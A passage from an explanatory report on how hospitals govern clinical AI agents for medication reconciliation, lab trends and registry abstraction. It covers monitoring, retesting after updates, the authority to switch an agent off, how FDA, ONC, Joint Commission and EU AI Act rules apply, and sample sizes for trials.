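The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry body. Hospitals should name the people responsible for monitoring each tool, test it regularly and stay in contact with the vendor about updates, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also lists a dashboard and a process for reporting errors.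 The recommendations cover the right topics but give few numbers, because CHAI describes them as high-level and leaves hospitals to interpret them flexibly.

A dashboard that shows only how often pharmacists reject the agent's drafts can be misleading, because that rate falls both when the drafts improve and when pharmacists check them less. One pharmacist should keep compiling a few medication lists each week without seeing the drafts, so the hospital can compare the two.

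Staff should report the agent's errors, including those caught in time, through the system they already use for medication errors and falls. Each report should state the agent's version. The Joint Commission and CHAI also encourage hospitals to send reports, without names, to independent organisations. An error that one hospital sees once a year could then become visible across 50 hospitals.

The result of an acceptance test applies only to the version tested. The hospital should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model, when anyone edits the instructions or search tools, and when a registry issues new definitions or a department adopts a new note template. Suppose the old version handled 280 of 300 test charts correctly and the new one handles 284. The new version could be getting 12 charts right that the old one got wrong, and eight wrong that the old one got right. A clinician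 should read those eight before the hospital accepts the update. Each test should also include some new charts, since a developer who repeatedly sees the same 300 will end up tuning the agent to them.

This only works if the vendor can't replace the model without warning, so the contract should fix the version, require notice of changes and let the hospital return to the previous version.

Staff on duty need to be able to switch the agent off without phoning the vendor, and to know who will do its work afterwards. If the agent prepares medication histories for 20 patients a day and the pharmacy has cut its staff accordingly, staff will be reluctant to switch it off. The hospital should rehearse a day without the agent, as it would for a failure of the record system. One named clinician, or a deputy at night, should have the authority to stop the agent and to refuse an update.

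### What the rules required in late 2026

Few current rules were written for chart agents. The table gives one interpretation of how they apply and is not legal advice.

| Rule | Medication reconciliation | Lab trend analysis | Registry abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA policy on decision support | Probably exempt if it reports discrepancies to a clinician; probably a medical device if it changes orders | Probably exempt for ordinary trends; a device if it raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition | Probably not a device |
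| US certification of record software | Covers the reconciliation function, not the agent's accuracy | No specific requirement | Covers the format of reports to cancer registries |
| Joint Commission | Long-standing duty to compare medication lists; AI guidance is voluntary | Voluntary AI guidance | Voluntary AI guidance |
| EU AI Act | Probably high-risk if the software is a medical device | Depends on the intended use | Probably not high-risk |

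The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts decision-support software if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in non-binding guidance dated 29 January:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results and discharge summaries.
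- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA includes medication reconciliation among its examples of notifications that meet the third criterion. An agent that reports a discrepancy to a pharmacist and shows its sources therefore probably qualifies, while one that changes the order itself replaces the pharmacist's judgement. A draft that proposes a single action fails the third criterion, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The surgeon has several reasonable options for the man whose apixaban nobody restarted after his hip replacement, so FDA might enforce the rules for a draft that offered only one.

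Software that makes recommendations to patients or carers is a device under the guidance. A voice agent that only asks a patient which medications she takes may not count as one, but an agent that advises her to stop taking a tablet would.

FDA treats a single lab result as medical information and continuous readings as a pattern, and acknowledges a continuum between them. Its exempt examples include software that interprets a hospital patient's daily basic metabolic panel and suggests intravenous fluids. That panel includes creatinine, so a trend from ordinary blood tests seems close to the example. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) classifies software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device, partly because a clinician who must act at once has no time to check it. Software that warns of acute kidney injury could be exempt or a device,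 depending on how urgently the warning calls for action.

Registry answers don't recommend treatment, and the same law separately exempts software for a hospital's administrative support. That exemption probably covers an abstraction agent, though a registry used for research and quality measurement isn't purely administrative.

An exemption means only that FDA won't review the product, so the hospital's own test may be the only independent check of whether it works. The fourth criterion also assumes that clinicians who can check a recommendation will do so. FDA discusses automation bias in the guidance, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that showing the sources often isn't enough to prevent it.

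Certification rules used to give hospitals some help with that test. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies US record software. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that developers who supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to disclose its intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation. A rule published on 28 October 2026 removes this "model card" requirement and the duty to manage the tool's risks, effective 28 December.

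ONC says its *HTI-5 Final Rule* is meant to reduce costs for developers. Developers had reported that most clinical users didn't engage with the model card information, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. Both positions make sense, because the committee that buys the software should read a model card even though a busy nurse won't. Hospitals can still demand the same information by contract, and Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements with vendors.

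Under the rule, certified software must still support reconciling clinical information, but it no longer has to display data from two sources at the same time. A hospital that wants pharmacists to see both medication lists beside the agent's draft should therefore make sure that its software can do this. ONC also kept the criterion for reporting to cancer registries, but that criterion covers how software sends the data, not whether the answers are right.

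ONC has left open whether access to health records includes access by automated systems such as autonomous AI. It proposed to clarify that it does, but didn't adopt the change, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The next proposed rule could appear before the end of 2026.

The Joint Commission's older requirement on medication information matters more for daily work than its AI guidance. Hospitals must find out what medications a patient takes, compare them with what the hospital orders and resolve any differences. A good-faith effort is enough when the patient can't give a full account. An agent can do part of this work, but the hospital remains responsible for the result. The commission reorganised its hospital standards in January 2026, so hospitals should check the current wording. It now offers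 a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*.

Registries and Medicare audit a sample of submitted charts, and the hospital is responsible for its entries whether a person or an agent produced them. Medicare's regulation on hospital quality reporting has set a 75% pass mark for measures abstracted from charts. An agent could pass such an audit and still be too inaccurate for registrars to trust, so a hospital shouldn't use the audit's threshold as its own.

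The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Software that informs treatment decisions usually counts as a medical device, so an agent that proposes medication changes would probably fall under the 2028 date. The EU's medical device rules already apply.

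### Trials first, or use first?

Some researchers want prospective trials before hospitals rely on these agents at all. Most published scores come from simulations and old records, so they don't show what happens when a tired physician reads the output. Evidence may also be harder to collect after launch, because staff stop doing the work by hand and the hospital can no longer compare the agent's work with theirs.

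Others point out that waiting also does harm. In the Munich study, some of the medication discrepancies at admission preceded a change in the patient's condition. Models also change faster than researchers can publish trials, so if a hospital waits for a perfect study, the model tested may no longer be sold when the results appear. Regulators in the United States have recently favored moving faster. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA's commissioner presented the January guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and that the agency issued it without asking for public comment.

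The harm from current errors is a good reason to change something, but it doesn't show that an agent is the right change. In the Australian emergency department, medication errors were much less common when a pharmacist agreed on a plan with the physician. A hospital that can hire more pharmacists should compare the agent with that option. A hospital with no pharmacist at night has a stronger case for trying an agent in draft mode, because its patients currently have neither during those hours.

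A trial also needn't take long. If 47% of patients now have an unintended discrepancy and the hospital hopes drafts will reduce this to 35%, a trial with about 260 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A service with 20 admissions a day could enrol them in 26 days. Rarer outcomes take longer to study. In Toronto, there were about five discrepancies that could have done severe harm for every 100 patients. To show that an agent halves such a rate, the trial would need about 850 patients in each group, which would take nearly three months to enrol. The hospital will need more patients if it assigns whole wards instead of individuals, because patients on one ward share the same staff.

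The hospital can run that trial during the first weeks of draft mode. It would give the drafts to randomly chosen wards first and to the others within a few months, so it can compare the two groups in the meantime. A randomised trial would add little for registry work, because abstractors can measure the errors directly by redoing a sample of charts blind.
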